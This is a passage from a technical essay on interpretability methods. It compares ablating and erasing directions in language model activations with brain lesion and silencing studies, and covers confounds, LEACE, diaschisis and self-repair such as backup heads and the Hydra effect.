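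An overlap of 0.02 is small, but each feature overlaps with 65,535 others. If one feature changes by 1 unit and every other feature is read along its own direction, the squares of the changes in those readings add up to at least 27 on average. Thresholds in neurons can filter out many small changes, so this total doesn't directly measure the effect on behaviour. The actual overlaps are also larger than the minimum. Miller and colleagues found that features did not become nearly perpendicular unless training penalized overlap. When they added such a penalty and adapted the model to it, they could swap one feature for another with less effect on the rest. In one arithmetic problem, a swap changed "Mike" to "Aquaman" and left the answer at 624. But the penalty changes the model, so this doesn't show that features in an ordinary model are as separable.

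An activation can have a component along r even when the feature named after r is absent. Suppose r represents an unclear request and (1, 0, 0) represents a medical topic. The activation (5, 0, 2) could consist of 5 units of the medical feature and 2 of something else. All 3 units along r then come from the medical feature. Ablating the "unclear request" direction cuts the medical readout from 5 to 3.2, even though the unclear-request feature was absent.

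### Directions that mix two concepts

Overlap can also come from the researcher's prompts. Suppose that a model adds a vector c to its activation when a request is unclear and a vector t when it is medical. If β is the share of medical prompts among the unclear requests minus their share among the clear ones, the difference of means is

c + βt

With 90% medical prompts in one group and 10% in the other, β is 0.8. If c and t are perpendicular and equally long, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with c, the intended concept, and 0.62 with t, the topic.

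Ablating this mixed direction works poorly for its intended purpose. It leaves 62% of the difference between clear and unclear requests within medical prompts, and it shrinks the difference between medical and other prompts by 22%. The remaining parts of these two differences point in opposite directions along a single line, so later layers receive a representation in which a more unclear request is also less medical.

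*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no eraser can avoid this conflict entirely. Suppose an eraser makes clear and unclear requests identical on average within each topic. If the two topics still differ on average, the clear and unclear groups must differ overall, because one contains more medical prompts. An eraser can therefore equalize the groups both overall and within topics only by also erasing the average difference between topics. The experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any set of vectors.

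*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering (2026)* measured the problem on ten concepts in a language model, using prompts that were about 90% from one of five topic groups. A difference-in-means estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 when the prompts were balanced. Subtracting the topic direction from the estimate raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed prompts contained the information needed to find the concept.

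Sometimes a direction is confounded with the answer the model gives. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models judged whether one sentence contradicted another or followed from it. When they got a contradiction wrong, they had nearly always answered "entailment". A direction estimated from successes and failures on these items therefore mostly captured a preference for one answer over the other. Estimating it by principal component analysis instead did not help, because the successes and failures still differed in the answer given.

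Matched prompts reduce such confounds, but they are hard to write. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a formality direction from pairs such as a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance and a request to text a friend about the quarter. These requests also differ in medium and audience. Where its data allow, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares alternative answers to the same question, though the answers can still differ in ways other than the intended one.

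### The component that every activation shares

Activations in a language model often have a large average component, μ, that varies little between prompts. Estimating a direction by a difference of means cancels μ out. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a variant for cases without matched prompts, which subtracts the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. But neither procedure makes the resulting direction, r, perpendicular to μ, so ordinary ablation still removes any part of μ that lies along r.

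In the earlier example, the two groups had average activations (4, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1). If the groups are equally large, μ = (2.5, 2, 1) and μ·r = 3.1. The activation (5, 0, 2) has a component of 3 along r, close to this mean. Setting the component to zero changed the readout w = (0, 1, 0) from 0 to −2.4. Setting it to its mean instead adds 0.1r and changes the readout to only 0.08. Nearly all of the side effect of zeroing therefore came from removing the mean component, which carries no information about this particular prompt.

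### Erasing a concept with less damage

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, asked how to erase a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. They counted a concept as erased when no linear classifier could predict it better than by always giving the same answer. They proved that this happens exactly when the groups have the same average activation. Many transformations achieve it, and least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one with the smallest average squared change. For a concept with two values, it reduces to

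h' = h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·r)] r

where v = Σ⁻¹r and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together.

Like directional ablation, LEACE subtracts a multiple of r, but it calculates the amount differently. It measures the activation from the mean, so the average activation doesn't change. It also measures along v instead of r, which lets it discount variation unrelated to the concept. For example, the component along r might also rise with prompt length, and length might affect another direction too. LEACE uses that other direction to estimate how much of the component comes from length, and leaves that part in place. LEACE is the closest counterpart in models to a toxin that spares fibres of passage.

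Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With an older method, SAL, which makes neither correction and is equivalent to ordinary directional ablation when a concept has two values, the error rose to 3.24, higher than the 2.90 from guessing each token by its overall frequency. So about three-fifths of the damage under SAL came from how it erased the information. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69, so with only that control, the SAL result would have looked like strong evidence that the model depends on parts of speech as much as on context.

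The choice of method can also change where a function appears to be. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The effect was largest at layer 11 when they used LEACE, but at layer 6 when they used an earlier method that removed 360 dimensions.

LEACE changes the activations as little as possible when it erases a concept, but it can still remove a lot of useful information that correlates with the concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as plumber, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.02. After they erased the stereotype, the figure was 3.50 with SAL, 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with their own method,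 SPLICE. SPLICE also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label chosen by the researcher. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the figure from 15.71 to 24.27, so preserving the covariance does not preserve the behaviour exactly. SPLICE protects only the information that researchers label, and it sometimes fails in middle layers, where they usually ablate directions.

### Dormant pathways

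All of these methods assume that if removing a direction changes the output, the model uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network in which that assumption fails. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so its output is x. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also equals x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

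The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two units that play no part in the computation. Makelov and colleagues replaced the component along v for the input 1 with its value for the input 5. The hidden values became (3, 2, 1) and the output became 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v stored the input. In fact, the difference in the first unit between the two inputs had activated the second unit, which they call a dormant pathway.

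Ablation can lead to the same error. Removing the component along v from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0. Removing the third unit also gives 0. Both ablations abolish the behaviour, but only the second removes something the network was using.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They trained a direction in the neurons of one feed-forward block to change the answer. Swapping the value along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, although swapping the activations of the whole block slightly strengthened that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They concluded that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion,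 which is some reassurance for directional ablation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects the correct direction. In the toy network, part of the third unit's direction also has no effect on the output, because a change in the third unit can cancel a change in the second. Dropping that part and repeating the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that carries the signal would count as an illusion under the test. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the trained direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They regarded these effects as facts about how networks represent information and thought it was wrong to call them illusions.

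The reply shows that splitting a direction in this way is not a reliable test, but the problem remains for claims about functional organization. The unmodified toy network never produces a nonzero second value, so an experiment that depends on one shows what the network could do, not how it normally works. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later took a similar position with Grant, Han and colleagues in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They found that common interventions often produce activations unlike any in ordinary runs. Some of these are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but others are not. In one small example, adding a difference of means flipped the network's decision for two kinds of input, and for one of them the flip came entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Grant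 and colleagues recommend reporting how unusual the altered activations are and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model. According to *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), this rules out only cross-talk in a linear readout. The next layer may already mix the two components.

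Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Ablation shortened the example activation from 5.39 to 4.47, so what remains is larger after rescaling than it was before ablation. A component that reads only the third entry, which is at right angles to r, therefore receives a value about 20% larger. This effect is much weaker in a real model, where r usually accounts for a small part of the activation.

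Neurons can also combine perpendicular directions. Suppose a neuron fires when the components along r and a perpendicular direction s add up to more than 4. If the components are 3 and 2, ablating r lowers the sum from 5 to 2, and the neuron stops firing. If the neuron writes along s, the component along s is then smaller in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models (2025)* found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions can change how strongly the model expresses the other. The paper therefore calls two directions representationally independent only if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged throughout the network.

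Whether two directions are perpendicular can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A model computes its output probabilities from dot products between its final vector and one vector for each token. Doubling the first entry of the final vector and halving that entry in every token vector would leave the probabilities unchanged. But the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) therefore defines separability by intervention, calling two concepts causally separable if changing one does not affect the distribution of the other. Separable concepts have roughly perpendicular directions only under a suitably chosen inner product, the rule for measuring angles.

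Perpendicular components can also be statistically related. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this for random unit vectors. If such a vector has a component near 1 along one axis, its components along all the others must be near 0. For real concepts, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes it as unlikely that the rest of an activation is ever free of information about the concept. A later layer may therefore still recover what an ablation removed.

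### Testing for overlap

A researcher who finds a side effect can re-estimate the direction from prompts with different topics, formats and wording. If ablating the new direction still abolishes the target behaviour but no longer causes the side effect, the original prompts were probably confounded. The direction should also work in a task where the suspected confound would lead to a different result. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tests directions on a rule other than the one used to estimate them, to see whether they capture reasoning or a preferred answer.

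If the researcher suspects a particular confound, with unit direction g, they can subtract it from r before ablating:

r' = r − (r·g)g

and then rescale r' to length one. This recovers the right direction in the example of unclear medical requests, because c and t are perpendicular. If the concept and the confound really do overlap in the model, the subtraction also removes part of the concept, and the target behaviour may survive for that reason.

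Ablating g alone is the counterpart of Rudebeck's small suction lesion. If it reproduces the side effect and leaves the target behaviour intact, the side effect probably came from r's overlap with g rather than from the concept r is named for. This ablation should remove about as much along g as the original one did, since removing more could cause a side effect of its own.

Comparing several directions for the same concept helps when nobody has a particular confound in mind. The five methods for estimating a sentiment direction gave similar but not identical results, and each direction presumably overlaps with somewhat different features. If ablating any of the five makes a model unable to classify film reviews, but only one ablation impairs its arithmetic, the arithmetic deficit probably reflects something peculiar to that direction. If all five ablations impair arithmetic equally, the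 comparison is less informative when the directions were estimated from the same reviews, because they could share a confound.

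## Diaschisis: effects on intact downstream processing

Even if well-balanced prompts yield a direction r that carries only one concept, ablating r could impair an ability that doesn't depend on that concept. The later layers learned to work with a residual stream that varies along r, and they may fail at unrelated tasks once that variation is gone. Neurologists call the equivalent in the brain diaschisis, in which a lesion destroys only its own target but an intact region elsewhere stops working normally because its input has changed. This differs from a lesion that cuts fibres of passage, which destroys wiring that belongs to another function.

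### From von Monakow to brain scans

Von Monakow first used the word "diaschisis" in 1902 and settled on a definition in 1914, according to Tataranu (2025), in *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, divide that definition into four parts: there is a lesion in one place, a distant region loses excitability, the lesion has interrupted the connections between the two, and the effect fades with time. The fading matters most for inferring function, because it offers a way to tell diaschisis from the loss of the damaged tissue's own function. Von Monakow had sudden injuries in mind, and Tataranu notes that the signs are clearest after acute damage and faint or absent when a lesion grows slowly.

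For decades, neurologists used diaschisis to explain almost any symptom that a lesion did not. From the late 1970s, scanners let them look for it directly. Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, pooled 66 studies of 3,021 patients and found reduced blood flow, metabolism or activity in an intact, connected region in 53% of patients. The rate ranged from 28% with one type of MRI to 67% with another.

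It is much less clear how often these remote changes affect behaviour. Of the 66 studies, 51 looked only at the cerebellum, where activity often drops on the side opposite a stroke in the cerebrum. Carrera and Tononi report that nobody had found a definite symptom of this drop. In some patients with strokes in the cortex, metabolism in the opposite hemisphere fell only days or weeks later, while they were getting better. The evidence for an effect on behaviour is stronger when the damage is deep in the brain. One patient with a stroke in the left anterior thalamus had severe amnesia, and a scan showed low metabolism in the posterior cingulate, a cortical area the anterior thalamus projects to.

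A small lesion might weaken responses in distant, undamaged parts of the brain. Patient SM has a lesion of about one cubic centimetre on the right side of the brain, yet recognizes objects so poorly that doctors at first suspected damage to both sides. SM named 61% of intact pictures, against 97% for healthy people. Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, recorded SM's brain waves and found weakened responses to shape in the undamaged left hemisphere too, though only in one frequency band. But von Monakow's definition requires such remote effects to fade, and SM's was still present at 47, after an injury at 18. A recording also can't show whether the weak responses on the left contribute to SM's poor object recognition.

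### Skills that survive a lesion but not silencing

The clearest demonstration comes from *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, in which Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours, into the motor cortex of five rats, and their performance collapsed. They also gave two of these rats larger doses, after which the two made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

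Rats with permanent lesions of motor cortex perform the skill normally when tested 5 to 10 days later, even though the lesions are far larger than the region the drug reached. From the drug's effect, most researchers would conclude that motor cortex produces the movements. The team found the discrepancy by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat could still do the task.

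Nobody knows which circuits store the rats' skill, so Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped. The nucleus Nif excites another nucleus, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches or of adults without an HVC. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC does not explain the change. In five other birds, the team destroyed Nif on both sides. These birds didn't sing until the second day after surgery, and their songs were then close to normal.

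To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. They attempted this in 11 birds and analysed the four in which they destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were reliably back to normal. HVC's activity during song also returned to its old pattern, and by the third day any remaining difference was within the recordings' normal drift.

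The recovery without practice rules out relearning. If the birds had rehearsed, another circuit might have learned the song in Nif's place. The four birds with HVC recordings did sing while recovering, so the evidence against relearning comes from the rats and from the birds with lesions on both sides, which regained their individual songs without rehearsal.

Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour currently depends on its activity but gets no essential information from it. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing Nif shows only that song currently depends on Nif's activity. The song's return after Nif is lesioned shows that other circuits store it and can produce it once they have adjusted. HVC apparently needs a certain level of excitation, some of which Nif normally provides. In a computer model of HVC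 as a chain of neurons, removing Nif's input made activity travel more slowly and often stop early. Letting each neuron adjust its own threshold reversed this. The birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesions, though the researchers could not exclude other mechanisms.

### Recovery can also mislead

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, found a case where recovery probably didn't mean that the silenced area had been merely permissive. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of trials. Detection was much worse on those trials. When they instead silenced the cortex for whole sessions, the mice had largely recovered by the first full day.

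The team then went back to silencing the visual cortex on only a third of trials, and the deficit returned. If other areas had adjusted permanently to the missing input, brief silencing should no longer have mattered. The mice also didn't start each session of continuous silencing badly, as they should have if the adjustment had worn off between sessions, when the cortex was active. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and switch to another route when it is unavailable. For eye movements, Bell and Bultitude similarly report that animals recover after losing either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus but not after losing both, which suggests that each can stand in for the other.

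### Why an ablation resembles acute silencing

Directional ablation is closer to the muscimol injection than to the lesion, because it takes effect from the first token of the prompt and the frozen later layers never adjust to it. A side effect in another domain is therefore comparable to the disrupted song on the day of the injection, and there is no recovery period that could show whether the later layers can work normally without the ablated direction.

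Silencing one brain region can disrupt a connected region severely or hardly at all. Li, Chen and colleagues describe both extremes in mice in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*. Silencing the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse, whereas silencing a motor area on one side of the brain hardly affects its counterpart on the other, despite abundant connections between them. They also found that silencing spreads within the cortex. The light they used fell to half its strength 0.135 millimetres to the side, but the loss of activity extended about a millimetre because silenced neurons stopped providing input to their neighbours. They advise measuring activity throughout the circuit instead of inferring it from behaviour. Such measurement is far easier in a language model than in a mouse.

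An ablation can disrupt later processing in at least three ways: by creating combinations of activations that never occurred in training, by rescaling what remains, and by changing the text that the model generates.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

Suppose that in ordinary text the components along r and a perpendicular direction s are always within 1 unit of each other. Values of 0 and 5 are both common along each direction, but ablating r turns the pair (5, 5) into (0, 5), which never occurs in ordinary text. A neuron that fires only when the component along s exceeds the one along r by at least 2 would have been silent throughout training, but the ablation activates it. Its output was never corrected during training, so it could disrupt any later computation.

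Some interventions take one coordinate from one natural activation and the rest from another. Grant and colleagues prove that, if one tries enough combinations, some must fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. The result also applies to a direction r, because one can rotate the space until r is an axis.

The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In one of Grant and colleagues' small networks, an intervention produces the intended answer but leaves a normally inactive unit at 0.5. A signal from the context adds to that unit's effect on a third possible answer. Once the signal exceeds 0.75, the network switches to the third answer. In the unaltered network, no signal below 1 would cause that switch. A direction could likewise pass every test on clarifying questions and then disrupt arithmetic, because arithmetic prompts supply the missing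 part of the signal.

Measuring how unusual an ablated activation is cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a better measure is also hard to develop, because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so the measure cannot be checked against known cases.

It is at least possible to calculate how far an ablation pushes each prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, pair every prompt with a counterpart of the opposite class, such as a true statement with a false one. Let m be the midpoint between the two activations of the component under study, and let Δ be the counterpart's activation minus the prompt's own. Replacing the activation with v then gives a dose of

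λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the prompt its counterpart's value. Doses below −1 or above 1 give values outside the range between the two members of the pair. The experiments mostly concern single neurons, but the formula works equally well for the component along a direction.

In the example of clear and unclear requests, unclear requests averaged 5.6 along r and clear ones averaged 0.6. For an unclear request and its counterpart at those values, m is 3.1 and Δ is −5, so zeroing the component gives a dose of −1.24, slightly past the counterpart. If the two values were 3.6 and 2.6, the midpoint would be the same but the dose would be −6.2. The same ablation can be mild for one prompt and extreme for another, particularly one that hardly differs from its counterpart along r. Such small differences could easily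 occur in a domain where the concept is irrelevant, which is where researchers look for side effects.

### Rescaling what remains

The rescaling that precedes each layer, called layer normalization, enlarges whatever an ablation leaves in place, so it can spread the effects to every direction. If c is the cosine similarity between the activation and r, the remaining components grow by a factor of

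1/√(1 − c²)

This is only 0.5% when c is 0.1, but 15% when c is 0.5, so the effect could be serious for a direction that includes much of the average activation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this rescaling after ablating an attention head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. On the 2% of tokens that the head affected most, the normalization factor shrank in every case when the head's output was set to zero, in 98.75% of cases when it was replaced with the mean, and in 90.66% when it was replaced with a value from another prompt. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the result as a zero-sum relationship, in which losing one component amplifies all the others.

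Both works treat the amplification as a form of self-repair because it strengthens other components that favour the right answer. But it strengthens irrelevant and misleading components just as much. Immediately before the output, amplifying every component equally makes the model more confident without changing how it ranks the possible tokens. In earlier layers, it can also cause a neuron that was just below its threshold to fire.

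The available measurements suggest that rescaling usually plays a minor part. To identify backup heads, which take over when other heads are missing, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) replayed ablated runs of GPT-2 small with the normalization factors frozen at their values from the intact run. The score for separating backup heads from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so rescaling had been obscuring the backup effect rather than creating it. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Neither result measures harm to unrelated abilities, and ablating a large direction at every layer could have a bigger effect than ablating a few components.

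### Errors that return through the text

Because a language model reads its own output, one wrong word early in an answer can disrupt later processing, even in parts of the model that the ablation hardly affects. Suppose that an ablated model makes a damaging error on 1% of tokens, independently each time. Only 1% of one-token answers will contain an error, but 87% of 200-token answers will contain at least one. The model would then fail at long proofs but still manage short sums, which is the same pattern that a resource artefact produces. Ahmad and colleagues read the model's verdict from a single token, so their results don't test for this effect.

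Researchers can isolate the effect of accumulated errors by exchanging texts between the intact and ablated models. In one test, the intact model writes a solution and researchers measure how much probability the ablated model gives each token. If the ablated model predicts this text well but does badly when writing its own solutions, accumulated errors explain much of the deficit. In another test, the intact model continues a solution that the ablated model began. If the intact model also goes wrong, the text it received caused the failure, which is almost literally diaschisis.

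### No recovery with fixed weights

The comparison with the finches does not hold for recovery. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, explain that long-range connections in the human cortex are almost all excitatory, so a region cut off by a stroke loses excitatory input. Its neurons can respond by becoming more excitable, partly through weaker inhibition. In one group of stroke patients, receptors for the main inhibitory transmitter decreased between the first and third months, and patients with larger decreases recovered more movement.

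A network with fixed weights has no such homeostasis. Its ablated layers will respond to the same prompt in the same way even after a million other prompts. If a deficit persists for months after a stroke, a neurologist has some reason to think that diaschisis is not the cause, but in a model the persistence of a deficit is no evidence either way.

A lesion that removes excitatory input usually reduces activity in the regions that received it, whereas an ablation can increase or decrease a later component's input. If the researcher projects the direction r out at every layer, the later layers are not strictly intact, because the ablation also deletes whatever they write along r. Ablating at a single layer is therefore a closer parallel to diaschisis.

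### Telling disruption from lost information

Suppose that ablating the clarifying-question direction also impairs arithmetic. Either arithmetic uses the concept that the direction carries, or the ablation has disrupted later layers that do arithmetic without it. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Arithmetic uses the concept | The ablation disrupts later layers |
|---|---|---|
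| Replace the component with its average over varied prompts | Deficit remains | Deficit mostly disappears |
| Restore the normalization factors of the intact run | Deficit remains | Deficit shrinks if rescaling caused it |
| Restore later components to their values for the same sum in a request with the opposite concept | Deficit remains | Deficit disappears if those components were disrupted |
| Remove a gradually larger fraction of the component | Deficit grows from the start | Deficit may appear suddenly beyond the natural range |
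| Train the ablated model briefly on text without arithmetic | Deficit remains | Deficit shrinks |

An average value acts like a steady input from Nif that carries no information about the song. As with optimal ablation, the prompts used to compute it should include many that do not require the ability being tested. Otherwise, a direction that arithmetic uses could look merely permissive. A deficit that persists after this replacement is weaker evidence than one that disappears, because even an average value can form an unnatural combination with the rest of the activation.

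When restoring later components, the source of their values also matters. If a researcher copies the values from the intact run on the same prompt, arithmetic may recover under either explanation, because those values already include any use the components made of r. The researcher could avoid this by taking the values from a matched request. For example, they could put the same sum in a clear request and an unclear one, ablate r in the first, and restore the later components to their values in the second. Those values come from a working model but reflect an unclear request rather than a clear one.

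Varying the size of the ablation is a less decisive test of whether a deficit comes from lost information or from disruption. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion to the dose within the natural range, so losing information that the model uses should produce a gradual decline. But disruption can also grow with the dose, as it did in the finches, where destroying more of Nif changed HVC's activity more. A gradual deficit therefore fits both explanations, although a sudden one outside the natural range points to disruption. The probability of the right answer is a better measure here than accuracy, which can drop abruptly even when the probability declines smoothly.

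Brief training is the nearest equivalent to waiting for the birds' second day. The ablation stays in place while the model trains on ordinary text with all arithmetic removed, so the later layers can adapt to their new input without being trained on the lost skill. An unablated copy should receive the same training, in case the text itself changes the score. Even then, recovery could mean that the model has learned to carry the concept along another direction. The mice found another route within about a day, so a quick recovery does not exclude this. If the recovered model's arithmetic still changes when the researcher alters only the concept in the prompt, the model is probably using the concept by another path.

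## Compensation, self-repair and retraining

A patient who has lost part of the brain can sometimes still do what that part used to do. Other tissue may do the same job, or the patient may have found a different way to perform the task. The deficit then understates what the lost part did, and if there is no deficit, a neurologist may wrongly conclude that the part did nothing.

Reading aloud can survive damage in this way. A reader can pronounce a regularly spelled word by recognizing it whole or converting its letters into sounds, and *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* points out that someone who loses the first ability can still use the second. This is an example of degeneracy, which *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* defines as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. How much people rely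 on each route depends partly on how they learned to read, so the same lesion could severely impair one person's reading and hardly affect another's.

*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* distinguishes degeneracy, such as being able to lift a cup with either hand, from redundancy, such as using both hands when one would do. Genon and colleagues explain that, because of degeneracy, a function may have no brain area that is both necessary and sufficient for it. This ended brain researchers' hope of finding the necessary areas from lesions and the sufficient areas from scans.

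### The normal system minus a part

Neuropsychologists who use damaged minds to learn about the normal mind assume that damage can weaken or delete components and connections but cannot add new ones. Critics of this subtraction assumption object that brains reorganize after injury. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, reply that a reorganized brain need not perform any new functions.

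The main example is the visual word form area, a region on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. When a stroke destroys it, scans often show extra activity in the matching region on the right. The right-hand region may have taken over the lost function, or it may belong to a less efficient reading route that the patient always had but rarely needed. It may even be interfering with reading. In one study of aphasia, magnetic pulses that disrupted active areas in the undamaged hemisphere improved patients' speech. In other patients, abilities that had returned after a first stroke largely disappeared when a second stroke hit the opposite hemisphere, which suggests that this hemisphere had been supporting them.

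A takeover and an old backup route are both consistent with the subtraction assumption, because neither involves a function that the normal brain lacks. But a takeover misleads anyone trying to locate a function, because people can still perform the function without the original tissue.

An ablation cannot create components or connections in a language model with frozen weights, so the assumption that damage adds no new structure holds almost by definition. But components that contribute little in ordinary runs may contribute more after an ablation.

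### What projecting at every layer blocks

Three kinds of compensation can hide the effect of an ablation in a language model. In self-repair, later components offset part of the damage within the same forward pass, for example by adding more to the score of the right answer. Later layers can also recompute the removed information from the rest of the text and write it back into the residual stream. With further training, the ablated model can relearn what it lost.

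Projecting the direction r out at every layer and token blocks only part of the second kind. In the example where the next layer put back two of the three units along r, repeated projection removes those two as well. But a layer can write the same information along a direction perpendicular to r, and later components that read that direction can use it. Repeated projection also doesn't stop self-repair, because backup components can write the answer itself along other directions. Training can also build a new route that avoids r.

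The text around a token often contains enough information to reconstruct what is missing there. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examined recovery from corrupted inputs. In a toy model given sequences of length 80 with 30% of the input zeroed, a small share of the positions accounted for most of the recovery. The study corrupted inputs rather than ablating a direction, but its result suggests that a researcher who ablates at only some tokens could easily miss those that contribute most to recovery.

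### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair while studying GPT-2 small's name-completion task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified "name movers", attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers knocked these heads out, "backup name movers", which do not normally copy the name, began to do so.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how much backup heads can mask the effect of an ablation. It measures performance as the correct name's logit minus the other name's, where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Removing the three main name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The drop of about a tenth therefore understates how much the name movers normally contribute. Removing them together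 with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player was known for, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the replacement, which they called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

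*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B also compensates for ablations and was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components and so has a similar effect, but they did not test this.

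They also use a toy example to show that an ablation can leave the output unchanged for two opposite reasons. Suppose one component passes on the input u, and a second component adds something to it to give the output. In the first case, called erasure, the second component always subtracts whatever the first one adds. The output is 0 with or without the first component, which never affected it. In the other case, the second component adds nothing while the first is working but supplies u when the first is missing. The output is u either way, although the first component produced all of it before the ablation.

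### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and after the removal of a single attention head. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is what it writes straight into the logit of the correct next token, ignoring anything later components do with its output. The total effect of ablating the head is the actual change in that logit. Self-repair is the difference:

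self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the direct effect)

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components offset 60% of the loss.

If the logit had instead fallen by 0.7, the result would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result downstream breakage when the head's direct effect is positive, and diaschisis would be expected to produce it. But it could equally mean that later components normally use the head's output to find the answer, so the formula does not distinguish disruption from a real indirect contribution.

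"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in many later layers of several model families after individual attention heads were ablated, but the repair was seldom complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, and ablating the head improved the prediction. Rescaling by layer normalization restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though according to the paper this figure is only a rough guide.

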